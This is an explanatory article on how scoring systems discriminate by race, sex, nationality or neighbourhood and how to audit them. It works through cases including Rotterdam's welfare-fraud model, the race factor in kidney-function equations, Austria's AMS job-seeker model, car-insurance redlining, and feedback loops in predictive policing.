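# Scoring code that sorts people by race, gender or neighbourhood: documented cases and how to audit for bias

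## Scores, thresholds and protected attributes

Scoring code is a program that turns data about a person into a number, which an organisation uses to decide how to treat that person. Tax offices and welfare agencies use such numbers to choose whom to investigate, banks to decide who gets a loan, and employers to sort applicants. Some scoring code is a short rule that an official wrote, and some is a statistical model fitted to records of past cases. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, now write it on request. An audit for bias examines whether such a program treats people worse because of their race, sex or another legally protected trait, either directly or through data correlated with that trait.

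Between 2012 and 2023 the Dutch student-grant agency, DUO, used a very simple program to score students for the risk that they were receiving a grant they weren't entitled to. The program used only type of education, age and distance to the parents' address, not the students' origin. Vocational students, younger students and students who lived near their parents scored higher. More than 350,000 students received a score, according to Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*. For over ten years nobody noticed that the rule disproportionately affected students with a non-European migration background. In 2024 the responsible minister apologised on behalf of the government and announced EUR 61 million in compensation.

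### From data to a decision

A scoring system combines its inputs into one number and compares that number with a threshold, the score at which the treatment changes. The result determines what action follows. Flagging a person means placing them on the adverse side of the threshold. The following invented program checks people who receive a benefit, and an investigator visits everyone it flags.

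```
score = 0
if income_varies:         score += 2
if moved_within_a_year:   score += 2
if district == "North":   score += 1
if sex == "female":       score += 1
flagged = (score >= 4)
```

Suppose a woman in North and a man in South both have incomes that vary from month to month, and neither has moved. She scores 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and he scores 2, so the investigator visits her but not him, although their circumstances are the same.

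The effect of the two one-point lines is harder to see from the code. People with both a varying income and a recent move already have 4 points, whatever their sex and district, and people with neither can get at most 2. The one-point lines can therefore change the outcome only for people with exactly one of the two circumstances. Among those, only women in North reach 4, while women in South and men in North stop at 3. An auditor who compared women and men only in South would find different scores but no difference in who gets a visit.

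Somebody chose the points in a hand-written rule like this one. The body mass index, an example in the textbook chapter *Classification* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, is a score of the same kind. It is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, and with a threshold at 30 it can be read as a warning of diabetes. No one fitted the formula to diabetes cases, and it tends to overstate the risk for tall people.

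A trained model gets its weights from past cases. Each case has a set of inputs and a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Training searches for the combination of inputs that best reproduces the labels. The Dutch city of Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients with such a model from 2017 to 2021. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model, its source code and its training data. The data covered people the city had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The model ran 315 inputs through 500 decision trees. Each tree was a chain of up to nine questions such as "Is your gender female?", and each new tree corrected the errors of the earlier ones. The trees' results were added together and scaled to between 0 and 1 to give a risk score. The city ranked recipients by this score and referred the top 10 percent for investigation.

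A hand-written rule is easier to audit because anyone can read the line that adds a point for being female. In Rotterdam's model, the effect of sex was spread across as many as 4,500 questions, and an auditor could find it only by running the model. But a hand-written rule can still do harm. Michigan's MiDAS, a system for detecting unemployment-benefit fraud, seems to have done little more than compare records from different sources and look for discrepancies. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, reports that it accused over 40,000 people in two years and that an audit later found 93 percent of the accusations wrong.

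### Protected attributes and proxies

A protected attribute is a trait on which the law forbids or restricts unequal treatment. Britain's *Equality Act 2010* lists nine, including age, disability, religion, sex and race, and defines race to include colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins. Neighbourhood is not on the list, so in the benefit check sex is a protected attribute but district is not.

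District may still be a proxy, an input that is not itself protected but carries information about a protected attribute. If most people in North belong to one ethnic minority, a point for living in North is largely a point for belonging to that minority. Inputs with a much less obvious link to a protected attribute can also be proxies, so deleting the offending lines is an unreliable fix.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men receive the benefit. Half of each group has a varying income, and half lives in North. In the past year, 30 percent of the women and 20 percent of the men moved house. Within each sex, these three facts are unrelated to one another. The original program flags the 150 women who have a varying income and moved house, plus the 250 women who live in North and meet exactly one of those two conditions. Among the men, it flags only the 100 who meet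 both conditions. It therefore flags 40 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men.

With the sex and district lines deleted and the threshold still at 4, the program flags only people with both circumstances, which means 150 women (15 percent) and 100 men (10 percent). This removes most of the gap. The rest comes entirely from "moved within a year". Of the 500 people who moved, 300 are women, so knowing that a recipient moved raises the chance that the recipient is a woman from 50 to 60 percent. Although "moved within a year" is a weak proxy for sex, it is enough to make the program flag 50 percent more women than men.

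Deleting an input can achieve even less in a trained model, because someone will normally retrain the model without it, and training can shift weight onto the remaining inputs. *Classification* gives the example of web browsing. Visiting one particular site is only slightly more common among women, but a whole browsing history contains many such signals, which together can reveal gender quite accurately. A model with many inputs that loses the gender column may therefore infer gender from the rest and compute essentially the same function. This is harder with a short list of carefully chosen inputs.

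Barocas and Selbst (2015) saw no obvious way to decide how much correlation between an input and a protected attribute is too much, or how much relevance to the job excuses it. Their *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, given to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, describes how the company Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was among the best predictors of how soon an employee would quit. Evolv dropped the input because residential segregation ties distance to race, but other companies kept it.

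### Direct and indirect discrimination

The law treats a protected attribute written into the code separately from a proxy for one. Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute. Under section 13 of the *Equality Act 2010*, an organisation can defend such treatment as proportionate only where the attribute is age. The line that adds a point for being female is a very clear case of direct discrimination, at least for the women in North whose scores it raises above the threshold.

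Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that applies to everybody puts people who share a protected attribute at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation cannot show that the rule is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". The district line and "moved within a year" both fall under this test. The 15 and 10 percent above show a disadvantage but would not settle the matter, because the agency could reply that recent movers really do receive wrong payments more often and that it has no gentler way to find the errors. Whether that reply succeeds depends on evidence about movers, which the code does not contain.

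European Union law draws the same line. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which covers racial and ethnic origin in fields that include social protection and housing, accepts a neutral rule with unequal effects only if it serves a legitimate aim by means that are "appropriate and necessary". Its preamble notes that national rules may let people use statistical evidence to establish indirect discrimination, so an audit's figures can serve as legal evidence. The directive excludes differences of treatment based on nationality, whereas British law counts nationality as race, a difference that matters to anyone reading code. As an example of a neutral criterion that failed the test, Holstege and colleagues cite a European Court of Justice ruling on pension rules that treated part-time workers differently in Spain, where more than 80 percent of part-time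 workers were women. They place DUO's grant checks in the same legal category.

In the United States the corresponding terms are disparate treatment and disparate impact. In an employment disparate-impact case, according to Barocas and Selbst, the plaintiff first shows a disproportionate effect, the employer then argues business necessity, and the plaintiff may answer with a less discriminatory alternative. The doctrine's reach is disputed, and it is limited because the constitutional guarantee of equal protection covers only intentional discrimination. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its credit rules effective 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), and in October two organisations sued over the Bureau's changes, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*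 (2026).

### Right and wrong flags

This section has not yet considered whether the people the program flags were actually overpaid. Adding that information divides recipients into four groups: flagged and overpaid, flagged but not overpaid, overpaid but not flagged, and neither flagged nor overpaid.

| | The payment was wrong | The payment was correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | Right: the investigator finds the error (true positive) | Wrong: the investigator visits someone whose benefit is in order (false positive) |
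| **Not flagged** | Wrong: the error continues (false negative) | Right: the person hears nothing (true negative) |

"Positive" here means that the program flagged someone, which is bad news for that person. In hiring, it usually means an offer, and readers who move between the two fields often reverse the terms.

The threshold sets the balance between the two kinds of mistake. Suppose the score is the true probability p that a payment is wrong, a needless investigation does harm F, and a missed error does harm M. Flagging the person has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F, and leaving them alone has an expected harm of p × M. Flagging therefore does less expected harm when p is greater than F / (F + M). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If a needless investigation is four times as harmful as a missed error, it rises to 0.8.

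F and M are hard to set because their values depend on whose harms are counted. A needless investigation takes a few hours of an agency's staff time. For a resident of Rotterdam, it could mean a home visit in which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. The city told Lighthouse Reports that missed errors also affect residents, because the longer a wrong payment runs, the more unpleasant the outcome for them. However, the city did not set its threshold by this kind of calculation. Under a rule that selects the top 10 percent of scores, whether a person faces investigation depends partly on how everyone else scores.

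### Where discrimination can enter

Bias can enter a score through a term written into the code, a proxy, the label, the choice of past cases or the threshold. A hand-written rule has no label or training cases, but its author's beliefs about who cheats can bias the score in the same way when the author picks the points.

A label can mislead even when every entry in it is accurate. Rotterdam's "yes fraud" label covered unintentional breaches as well as deliberate ones, so a recipient who misunderstood a form went into the training data as a fraud case. A model trained on that label learns partly to find people who struggle with forms. The choice of what to predict also matters in tax audits. The US tax service audits Black taxpayers at about three to five times the rate of other taxpayers, although it does not use race to select returns. Gilman attributes the gap to the service's models,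 which predict whether a person has under-reported income rather than how much. The amount under-reported is less closely correlated with race, and the largest sums tend to belong to taxpayers who are not Black.

Past cases cause a different problem, because investigators rarely choose them at random. Some of Rotterdam's came from a random sample, but others came from anonymous tips or from "theme investigations" of groups such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Lighthouse Reports points out that if tips uncover more fraud than theme investigations do, and women are more often investigated because of tips, the model will associate women with fraud even if women and men cheat equally often. The training data also included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880, yet age was by far the most important input and being young raised the score.

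Changing the threshold can widen or narrow a gap between groups even when every score stays the same. In the original benefit check, with the same 2,000 recipients, a threshold of 3 flags 65 percent of women and 35 percent of men. At 4 the figures are 40 and 10 percent, and at 5 they are 15 and 5 percent. An agency that raised its threshold from 3 to 4 to spare people needless visits would halve the number of visits, but women would go from being nearly twice as likely as men to get a visit to being four times as likely.

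### The order of work in an audit

Auditors seldom get full access, so it makes sense to begin with the checks that need the least. Lighthouse Reports could run Rotterdam's model as often as they liked, but they never received the fraud labels. They could measure how much changing a person's sex or language moved the score, but not whether the model was wrong more often about women than about men.

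1. Establish what the score decides, about whom, at what threshold, and which law applies.
2. Read the code, or at least the list of inputs, for protected attributes and likely proxies. For a trained model, find out what the label records and how the past cases came to be in the data.
3. Run the program on the same record twice with one attribute changed (a flip test). This takes a working copy of the program and no knowledge of real outcomes.
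4. Compare the share flagged between groups, or the impact ratio, which compares their rates of favourable outcomes. The auditor now needs to know who belongs to which group, or a method for cases where nobody recorded it.
5. Compare error rates between groups. This takes true outcomes, preferably from people whom the agency picked at random.
6. If the owner will not release the program, send in applications that match in everything except the attribute in question, and compare the answers.
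7. Weigh any gap against the organisation's justification, repair what fails, and run the same tests on the repaired version.

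## Formulas that name race, gender or nationality

An auditor who finds a line for race, sex or nationality in the code still has to work out how it affects people. Deducting points from women's scores can move some of them into a group that gets more help, and a term that makes an estimate more accurate on average can prevent people from getting a transplant. The effect depends on what the score decides and whose scores are near the threshold. Researchers and officials wrote most of the known examples, but language models now produce such lines too.

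### Race in a kidney estimate

Doctors describe how well the kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood they filter per minute. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In 2009 a research consortium called CKD-EPI published an equation for this. The consortium developed it on 8,254 people and checked it on another 3,896, according to *Kidney function estimation equations*. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, it reads:

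```
GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^-1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 [if Black]
```

Earlier studies supported the last factor. In them, Black participants had more creatinine in their blood on average than other participants with the same measured GFR, according to *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research*. The review attributes the difference more to culture than to biology.

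In the United States, patients can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant once their GFR falls to 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. A patient with an estimate of 18 qualifies. For a Black patient with the same age, sex and blood result, the formula multiplied that estimate by 1.159, giving 20.9, so the patient had to get sicker before starting to accumulate waiting time.

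Two American kidney organisations set up a task force in July 2020. After ten months' work it recommended that all US laboratories switch to a new equation without race, as *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* recounts. The 2021 equation is a refit: its developers estimated the other numbers again instead of just deleting the race factor. For the same man it reads:

```
GFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^-1.200 × 0.9938^age
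```

The table applies both equations to men aged 55.

| Creatinine | 2009, not Black | 2009, Black | 2021, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 19.2 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| 3.6 | 17.9 | 20.8 | 19.1 |

At a creatinine of 3.6, the Black patient gains because his estimate drops below 20, while at 3.4 the other patient loses because his estimate rises above 20. Deleting the race factor from the old equation would have prevented that loss, but it would also have underestimated GFR more strongly in Black adults, according to *Comparison of three creatinine-based equations to predict adverse outcome*. The refitted equation slightly overestimates GFR in non-Black people and underestimates it in Black people, according to *CYSTATIN C*. The European federation of clinical laboratories still prefers the 2009 equation without the race factor. Estimates based on cystatin C, another blood marker, don't depend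 on race, but the test costs more and fewer laboratories offer it.

The race term was defensible as a statement about averages, and removing it made some estimates worse. The main objection is that it raised estimates only for Black patients, and at the transplant threshold an estimate that is too high delays care for a failing organ. The balance of harms can differ in other uses. Doctors also use GFR to set drug doses, and an estimate that is too low can lead to too small a dose.

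A check on the whole population can miss all this. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* reports almost perfect agreement between the old and new equations on who had kidney disease among 21,617 adults in Amsterdam. But the study used a threshold of 60, and few people in a general population are near 20.

The US transplant network banned race-based estimates of kidney function for new registrations from 27 July 2022, according to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*. The ban didn't help Black patients who had already joined the list late, so the network's board required hospitals to backdate their waiting times under a policy that took effect on 5 January 2023, according to HRSA's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*.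 UNOS's *Median of 1.7 years of waiting time awarded to Black kidney candidates* reports that 506 patients with corrected times received a kidney in the first six months. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had had their waiting times corrected, with a median gain of 1.7 years. Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues linked the correction to a rise in transplants among Black candidates, according to HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals*.

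The correction depended on old laboratory records. At one transplant centre, only 109 of 274 eligible Black patients got waiting time back, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*. The centre lacked the records for 104 of the eligible patients, and nine had died. An organisation may be unable to correct its past scores if it has discarded the inputs.

### The sex term that remains

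The 2021 equation still uses sex. It divides a woman's creatinine by 0.7 instead of 0.9, which lowers her estimate far more than a separate 1.012 multiplier raises it. A woman of 55 with a creatinine of 3.6 gets an estimate of 14.3, 25 percent lower than the 19.1 for a man of the same age and creatinine. A reader who notices only the multiplier could wrongly conclude that the equation raises women's estimates by about 1 percent.

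The usual justification for the sex factor is that women have less muscle on average and so produce less creatinine, which means that the same blood level indicates weaker kidneys. At the transplant threshold the factor works in women's favour, because they would be listed later if the formula treated them as men. The factor is based on an average, so it will underestimate kidney function in a very muscular woman. The evidence for it, like the evidence for the race factor, is a difference between groups at the same measured GFR. But the cause of the sex difference is better understood, and the race factor erred in the other direction, by overestimating kidney function in Black patients.

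### Race norms in the NFL settlement

To receive a dementia award under the National Football League's brain injury settlement, retired players had to show that their thinking had declined. Neuropsychologists judge test results against norms, which are the scores of healthy people of similar age and education. Many who examined the players also used separate norms for Black and white people, with lower averages for Black people.

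Suppose, with invented numbers, that healthy white people average 50 points on a test and healthy Black people 44, and that a player qualifies if he scores at least 15 points below the average for his race. If a white player and a Black player both score 34, the white player qualifies because he is 16 points below his average, but the Black player gets nothing because he is 10 points below his and the examiner finds no serious decline.

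Psychologists had developed such norms partly to protect Black patients. Someone who went to a poor school may do badly on a test without having any brain disease, and a lower norm prevents a false diagnosis. In the settlement, players needed a diagnosis to receive money, so the same adjustment denied awards to some Black players. Using it also meant assuming that each Black player had started at a lower level, though nobody had measured his starting level. Two retired players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued in 2020. The league and the players' lawyers agreed in 2021 to drop the race norms, and after a judge approved the change in 2022, Black players could have their earlier tests rescored.

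### Austria's job-seeker model

The Austrian public employment service, AMS, commissioned a model to predict how likely each unemployed person was to find work. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (2018), by its designers Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, gives one of the model's equations in full. The equation estimates the probability that a person will have at least 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months. It adds up the terms that apply to that person and converts the sum, z, into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−z).

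The reference person is an Austrian man under 30 with no more than compulsory schooling, a service job, steady past employment and no health impairment. His sum is 0.10, which gives 52 percent. Each row of the next table changes one characteristic, except the care-duties row, which also changes the person's gender to female.

| Difference from the reference man | Terms | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|
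| Woman | −0.14 | 49% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.14 − 0.15 | 45% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | 49% |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 35% |
| Citizen of another EU country | +0.16 | 56% |
| Citizen of a non-EU country | −0.05 | 51% |
| Health impairment | −0.67 | 36% |

The model counted care duties only for women, so a father with the same duties stayed at 52 percent. AMS explained in *Beurteilung Arbeitsuchender mithilfe eines Algorithmus* (2019), a reply to Austria's equal-treatment ombud, that its data showed an effect of care duties on unemployed women but none on men. The care line is therefore a second term that depends on sex, although its name doesn't mention sex.

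AMS put people with a predicted chance above 66 percent in a high group, people with a chance below 25 percent on a second, two-year prediction in a low group, and everyone else in a middle group. It planned to concentrate its more expensive support on the middle group. For example, a 40-year-old man might have an apprenticeship (+0.28), one earlier year with a spell of unemployment (+0.65) and a home in the third of five types of regional labour market (−0.18). With the age term, his sum is 0.72 and his chance is 67 percent, which puts him in the high group. A woman with the same record has a 64 percent chance, which puts her in the middle group, where she would get more support than he would.

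At the upper threshold, the deduction that caused a public outcry helped women. At the lower threshold a deduction would hurt them, but that threshold used other equations, and some of the full system's 96 equations raised women's scores in cases of long unemployment. AMS reported that women were over-represented in the middle group and under-represented in the other two. The published −0.14 proves that the model used sex directly, but not that women as a group would have lost support. Older people had more reason to worry, since AMS reported that they were over-represented in the low group.

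The service defended the terms as a description of whom employers actually hired. The Sozialministerium (2019), the responsible ministry, added that the system made discrimination in the labour market visible, and that special programmes for women and older people would continue. Critics answered in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* that the description reflected choices. The model treated women as one group, although some sectors prefer to hire them. It used no data on employers' hiring behaviour, which the service was allowed to collect. The critics also warned of a feedback loop, in which people with low scores get less help, find fewer jobs and so confirm the prediction in the next round of data.

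The defence answers the charge that the numbers were false, but it doesn't explain why people with a low chance of finding work should get less help, and there is good evidence against that part of the plan. In *Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen*, Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2022) reconstructed the groups for people unemployed between 2014 and 2017 and compared those who had received support with similar people who had not. Wage subsidies and temporary job projects helped the low group more than the middle group. Training raised employment more in the middle group in absolute terms, but proportionally more in the low group. Eppel and colleagues suspect that the idea that support is wasted on the low group came from raw results. People in the middle group more often have jobs after a course, but many of them would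 have found one anyway.

Austria's data-protection authority banned the system in August 2020, with effect from January 2021. It saw no sufficient legal basis and regarded the score as an automated decision, according to the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the country's highest administrative court. That court overturned a first ruling in favour of AMS. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that a lower court again sided with AMS on 1 September 2025, because advisers could override the score. The case concerned data protection, so the ruling does not settle whether the sex terms were unlawful discrimination. AMS had already deleted the system and its data before the ruling, and its head said it would not revive the project, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*.

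### Nationality in Dutch childcare benefits

AMS told the ombud that its three citizenship groups did not indicate ethnic origin, even indirectly. The Dutch tax authority's checks on childcare benefit show why an auditor should test such claims. The authority used a risk model to select applications for closer inspection. Gilman reports that as many as 30,000 parents, disproportionately from low-income and ethnic-minority families, faced fraud accusations and repayment demands, that more than 1,600 children went into foster care, and that the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

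The Dutch tax authority's risk model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, not dual nationality as many accounts say, according to an investigation the Dutch data-protection authority published in July 2020. The tax authority had separately kept records of dual nationality that it should have deleted, and in 2018 it still held them for about 1.4 million people. The investigators also found that officials had used nationality in searches for organised fraud. They judged all three practices unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority EUR 2.75 million.

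The EU's race directive does not cover nationality, but the regulator could rely on data-protection law instead. That law lets an agency process personal data only where its task requires them, and the regulator found that selecting risky applications did not require nationality. Foreign parents qualify only if they live in the country lawfully, which was a plausible reason to look at nationality. But officials could check residence status directly, and a foreign parent with a valid permit meets the condition just as a Dutch parent does.

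The figure of 30,000 counts everyone caught up in the affair, including people whom officials pursued over administrative mistakes, so an auditor can't tell from it how many people the nationality term alone selected.

### When leaving sex out does harm

American courts use risk scores in decisions on bail, sentencing and supervision. Women reoffend less often than men with the same record, so a score that ignores sex overstates their risk. Suppose 800 men and 200 women have identical records, and 60 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women will reoffend. A model that ignores sex gives all of them a score of 56 percent, so a court that detains everyone above 50 percent detains all 1,000. Adding sex to the model lowers the women's score to 40 percent, and the court releases them. The men's score rises to 60 percent, and they are still detained.

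*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that in Broward County, Florida, women who scored 7 out of 10 on COMPAS reoffended about as often as men who scored 5. COMPAS is a commercial risk score better known for the dispute over its error rates by race. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a male defendant's complaint that COMPAS had taken his sex into account. The court accepted that using sex made the score more accurate, and found that he had not shown that the sentencing judge relied on his sex.

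This is probably the best argument for keeping a protected attribute in a score, but accuracy alone isn't enough to justify it. The same reasoning would support a race term wherever rearrest rates differ by race, and few people who defend sex-specific scores would accept that. Rearrest also depends on where the police patrol, so policing may account for part of a gap between groups. Adding sex can also disadvantage men. If the sex-blind score in the example were 48 percent and the men's own rate 52 percent, adding sex would send men to jail whom the blind score would have released. In Britain, where direct sex discrimination has no proportionality defence, the argument might never be considered.

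### What to ask about such a term

The owner of the score should first say what the term corrects for, and the answer should name a quantity other than the one the score estimates. "Women produce less creatinine" can be checked, while "Foreign applicants are a higher fraud risk" only restates the term. The auditor can then ask whether the organisation could measure that quantity directly, as with cystatin C or a residence permit, instead of using the protected attribute.

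The evidence should come from people like those the program scores, and from an outcome that does not depend on the score or on earlier discrimination. The auditor needs to know how records assign people to groups, how precise the estimate of the coefficient is, and how accurate the formula is for each group when refitted without the term. If the score is used to ration help, the owner also needs evidence that the help works better for the people who get it than it would for those who don't.

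Finally, the auditor should find out who gains or loses at the threshold. The kidney factor of 1.159 could change the outcome only for Black patients whose estimate without it lay between 17.3 and 20, because the threshold of 20 divided by 1.159 is 17.3. In the published Austrian equation, the −0.14 could move a woman out of the high group only if a man with the same record had a chance between 66 and 69 percent. With the records, an auditor can count the people in such a band and find out how the change in treatment affected them.

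## Neighbourhood, language and spending as stand-ins for race

Ethnic groups often differ in where they live, which language they speak and how many relatives share their home, so inputs about any of these can be proxies for ethnicity. Rotterdam's fraud model, for instance, had inputs about recipients' language. To find such a proxy, an auditor has to know how each input varies between groups as well as read the code. In one of the best-documented cases, an American health-care score, the problem was the label rather than any single input.

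### Redlining and car insurance

Redlining means refusing people loans, insurance or other services because they live in a minority neighbourhood. In 1940 the insurer Travelers refused to cover the car of Thurgood Marshall, later a US Supreme Court justice. The company told him it refused because he lived in a "congested area", meaning Harlem, and not because of his race. MetLife, a life insurer, had openly treated Black applicants worse since the 1880s. In the 1960s, as insurers stopped asking about race, it began dividing cities into areas and set stricter criteria in the minority ones. In 2002 it agreed to pay up to $160 million in compensation, according to ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas*.

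Most American car insurers still base premiums partly on where the customer keeps the car. In 2015 a consumer group found that premiums were 70 percent higher on average in predominantly Black neighbourhoods than in other areas. A trade association replied that rates were "color-blind and solely based on risk", as ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* recounts. Premiums alone could not show who was right, because accidents might cost more in those neighbourhoods.

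In 2017 the newsroom ProPublica and the magazine Consumer Reports therefore compared premiums with what insurers had paid out in claims in each postcode. Only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas released suitable data. The reporters collected more than 100,000 premiums for liability cover, all for the same customer, a 30-year-old woman with a safe driving record. Two Chicago postcodes illustrate the comparison:

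| | East Garfield Park (mostly minority) | Lake View (mostly white) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly claims paid per car, all insurers | $172 | $216 |
| Geico's yearly premium for the same driver | $409 | $338 |
| Premium per dollar of claims | $2.38 | $1.56 |

In Illinois, 33 of 34 insurers charged at least 10 percent more in minority postcodes than in white postcodes with similar claims, and six charged over 30 percent more. In the other three states, the gaps appeared only in the riskiest neighbourhoods.

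Insurers answered that they do not collect information on race. That rules out a race term in their formulas but doesn't explain the price differences between territories. California's insurance department made a better objection, which was that the claims figures combined nearly all insurers, and one company's losses in a postcode can differ from the average. The reporters could check this only for Nationwide, which had disclosed its own losses in California. When they used those losses, the gap at its Allied subsidiary grew from 14 to 21 percent. One company's result proves little about the rest, but it would be odd if private loss data justified higher prices in minority postcodes at 33 of 34 insurers.

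The reporters never established exactly how the gaps arose, but California's rules offer a possible explanation. When insurers price thinly populated rural postcodes, which tend to be whiter, the rules let them consider neighbouring postcodes they choose themselves. Insurers often assigned the whole group a lower risk than the state's accident data supported. An auditor who checks only whether a formula uses postcodes would miss this, because the advantage comes from how the insurer groups them.

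British evidence points more towards risk. Citizens Advice, a consumer group, had said that people from ethnic minorities paid £307 more on average for motor insurance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers, tested this on 6 million policies, matched to ethnicity data for areas of 1,000 to 3,000 residents. The FCA's *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales* reports large differences between areas in both premiums and expected claims. The differences in premiums were much smaller after the FCA adjusted for individual risk and other characteristics of the area. Croucher (2025), in *FCA Links Car Insurance 'Ethnicity Penalty' To Claims Rates*, reports that higher claims costs explained the higher prices in most cases.

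The FCA had insurers' own predicted and actual claims costs, which ProPublica lacked. But if one of the area characteristics it adjusted for is itself a proxy for ethnicity, the adjustment hides part of the gap that the study was meant to measure. An auditor should ask for the result with and without each adjustment.

The newest American figures, on home insurance, come from the Consumer Federation of America. In July 2026 its *Redlined* (2026) reported a "racial premium gap" based on 216,151 quotes for the same homeowner and house value. The average premium was 16 percent higher in predominantly Black neighbourhoods than in predominantly white ones, and 30 percent higher in predominantly Hispanic ones, according to RISMedia. The Federation links the gap to small rating territories. Construction, coverage, environmental risk and the age of homes do not explain the gap in its data, according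 to Real Estate News (2026). In the appendices, the Federation adds controls in three steps but acknowledges that the method does not prove a causal link. Comparing premiums with claims would provide stronger evidence, and the Federation wants insurers' transaction data published every year.

### Postcode segments in a police forecast

Police in Durham, in the north of England, used a model called HART to forecast whether people they had arrested would reoffend. People with a moderate forecast, but not those with a high one, could enter a rehabilitation programme and avoid prosecution if they completed it. According to Fair Trials' *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled*, the force assessed 12,200 people 22,265 times between 2016 and 2021, and about 15 percent of the forecasts were high. Police Professional's *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* reports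 that the force stopped using HART in September 2020.

*Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) reports that HART learned from about 104,000 custody events and used 34 predictors, most of them about a suspect's criminal history. Two predictors were based on postcode. Big Brother Watch's *A Closer Look at Experian Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) traced one of them to Mosaic, which the credit-data company Experian sells to marketers and public bodies. Mosaic sorts postcodes into segments, including one called "Asian Heritage". Experian described the people in this segment as extended families in areas "with a strong South Asian tradition".

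The force stressed that race was not among the predictors and that officers made the decisions, according to *UK police are using AI to inform custodial decisions*. Race was indeed not on the list of inputs, but a postcode segment that a company defines partly by ethnicity is about as close as postcode data can get to an ethnicity field. The segment also applies to residents who are not Asian.

The segment's name does not show whether it raised or lowered anyone's forecast. HART had over 4.2 million decision points, each dependent on earlier ones, so an auditor would not have found out by reading them either. The auditor would have had to rerun the model with the segment changed.

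### Patrols that produce their own evidence

HART's developers also saw that using postcodes could create a feedback loop. If police concentrate on high-risk areas, they arrest more people there, and those arrests become training data for the next version. The same loop affects programs that decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed it mathematically. Suppose a patrol finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to area A and on 11 percent of visits to area B. The police make 1,000 visits a year and divide them in proportion to the crimes they found in each area the year before.

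| Year | Visits to A | Visits to B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 11 | 278 | 722 | 28 | 79 |
| 26 | 84 | 916 | 8 | 101 |

In year 2 the division is exactly right, because B has 52.4 percent of the crime and gets 52.4 percent of the visits. After that, B gets more than its share. Its count is now higher both because it has slightly more crime and because it had more visits, but the program treats the whole difference as crime. The ratio of visits grows by a tenth every year. In the model that Ensign and colleagues analyse, old records stay in the data, which slows the shift towards B, but the patrols still end up entirely there.

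Past discrimination can affect a program's predictions through the initial split of police visits. Suppose areas A and B both have a crime rate of 10 percent, but police begin with 400 visits to A and 600 to B. They find 40 crimes in A and 60 in B, so the next year they divide their visits the same way. The program keeps sending more police to B even though the crime rates are equal. Lum and Isaac (2016) simulated this for drug crime in Oakland, California, with PredPol, a commercial program that used only the place and time of recorded incidents. They used public-health data to estimate where drug users lived. The simulated patrols kept returning to the same neighbourhoods, and the predictions came to differ greatly from the estimated crime. Those neighbourhoods were predominantly Black, according to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019).

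Real programs also use crimes that residents report, which do not depend on where patrols go. Under the formula that Ensign and colleagues derive, B's share settles at 53.6 percent if reports get half the weight, close to the correct 52.4, and at 62.4 percent if they get a tenth. The loop is therefore worst for offences that hardly anyone reports, such as drug possession. These figures assume that residents of both areas report crime equally readily, which an auditor would have to check.

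Ensign and colleagues show that correcting the program's input data can stop the loop. The simplest correction is to divide the crimes found by the number of visits. In the table, this gives 10 percent for A and 11 percent for B every year, however the police divide their time. A police force can do this only if it keeps records of where its patrols went.

### Foreign ties and crowded homes in Denmark

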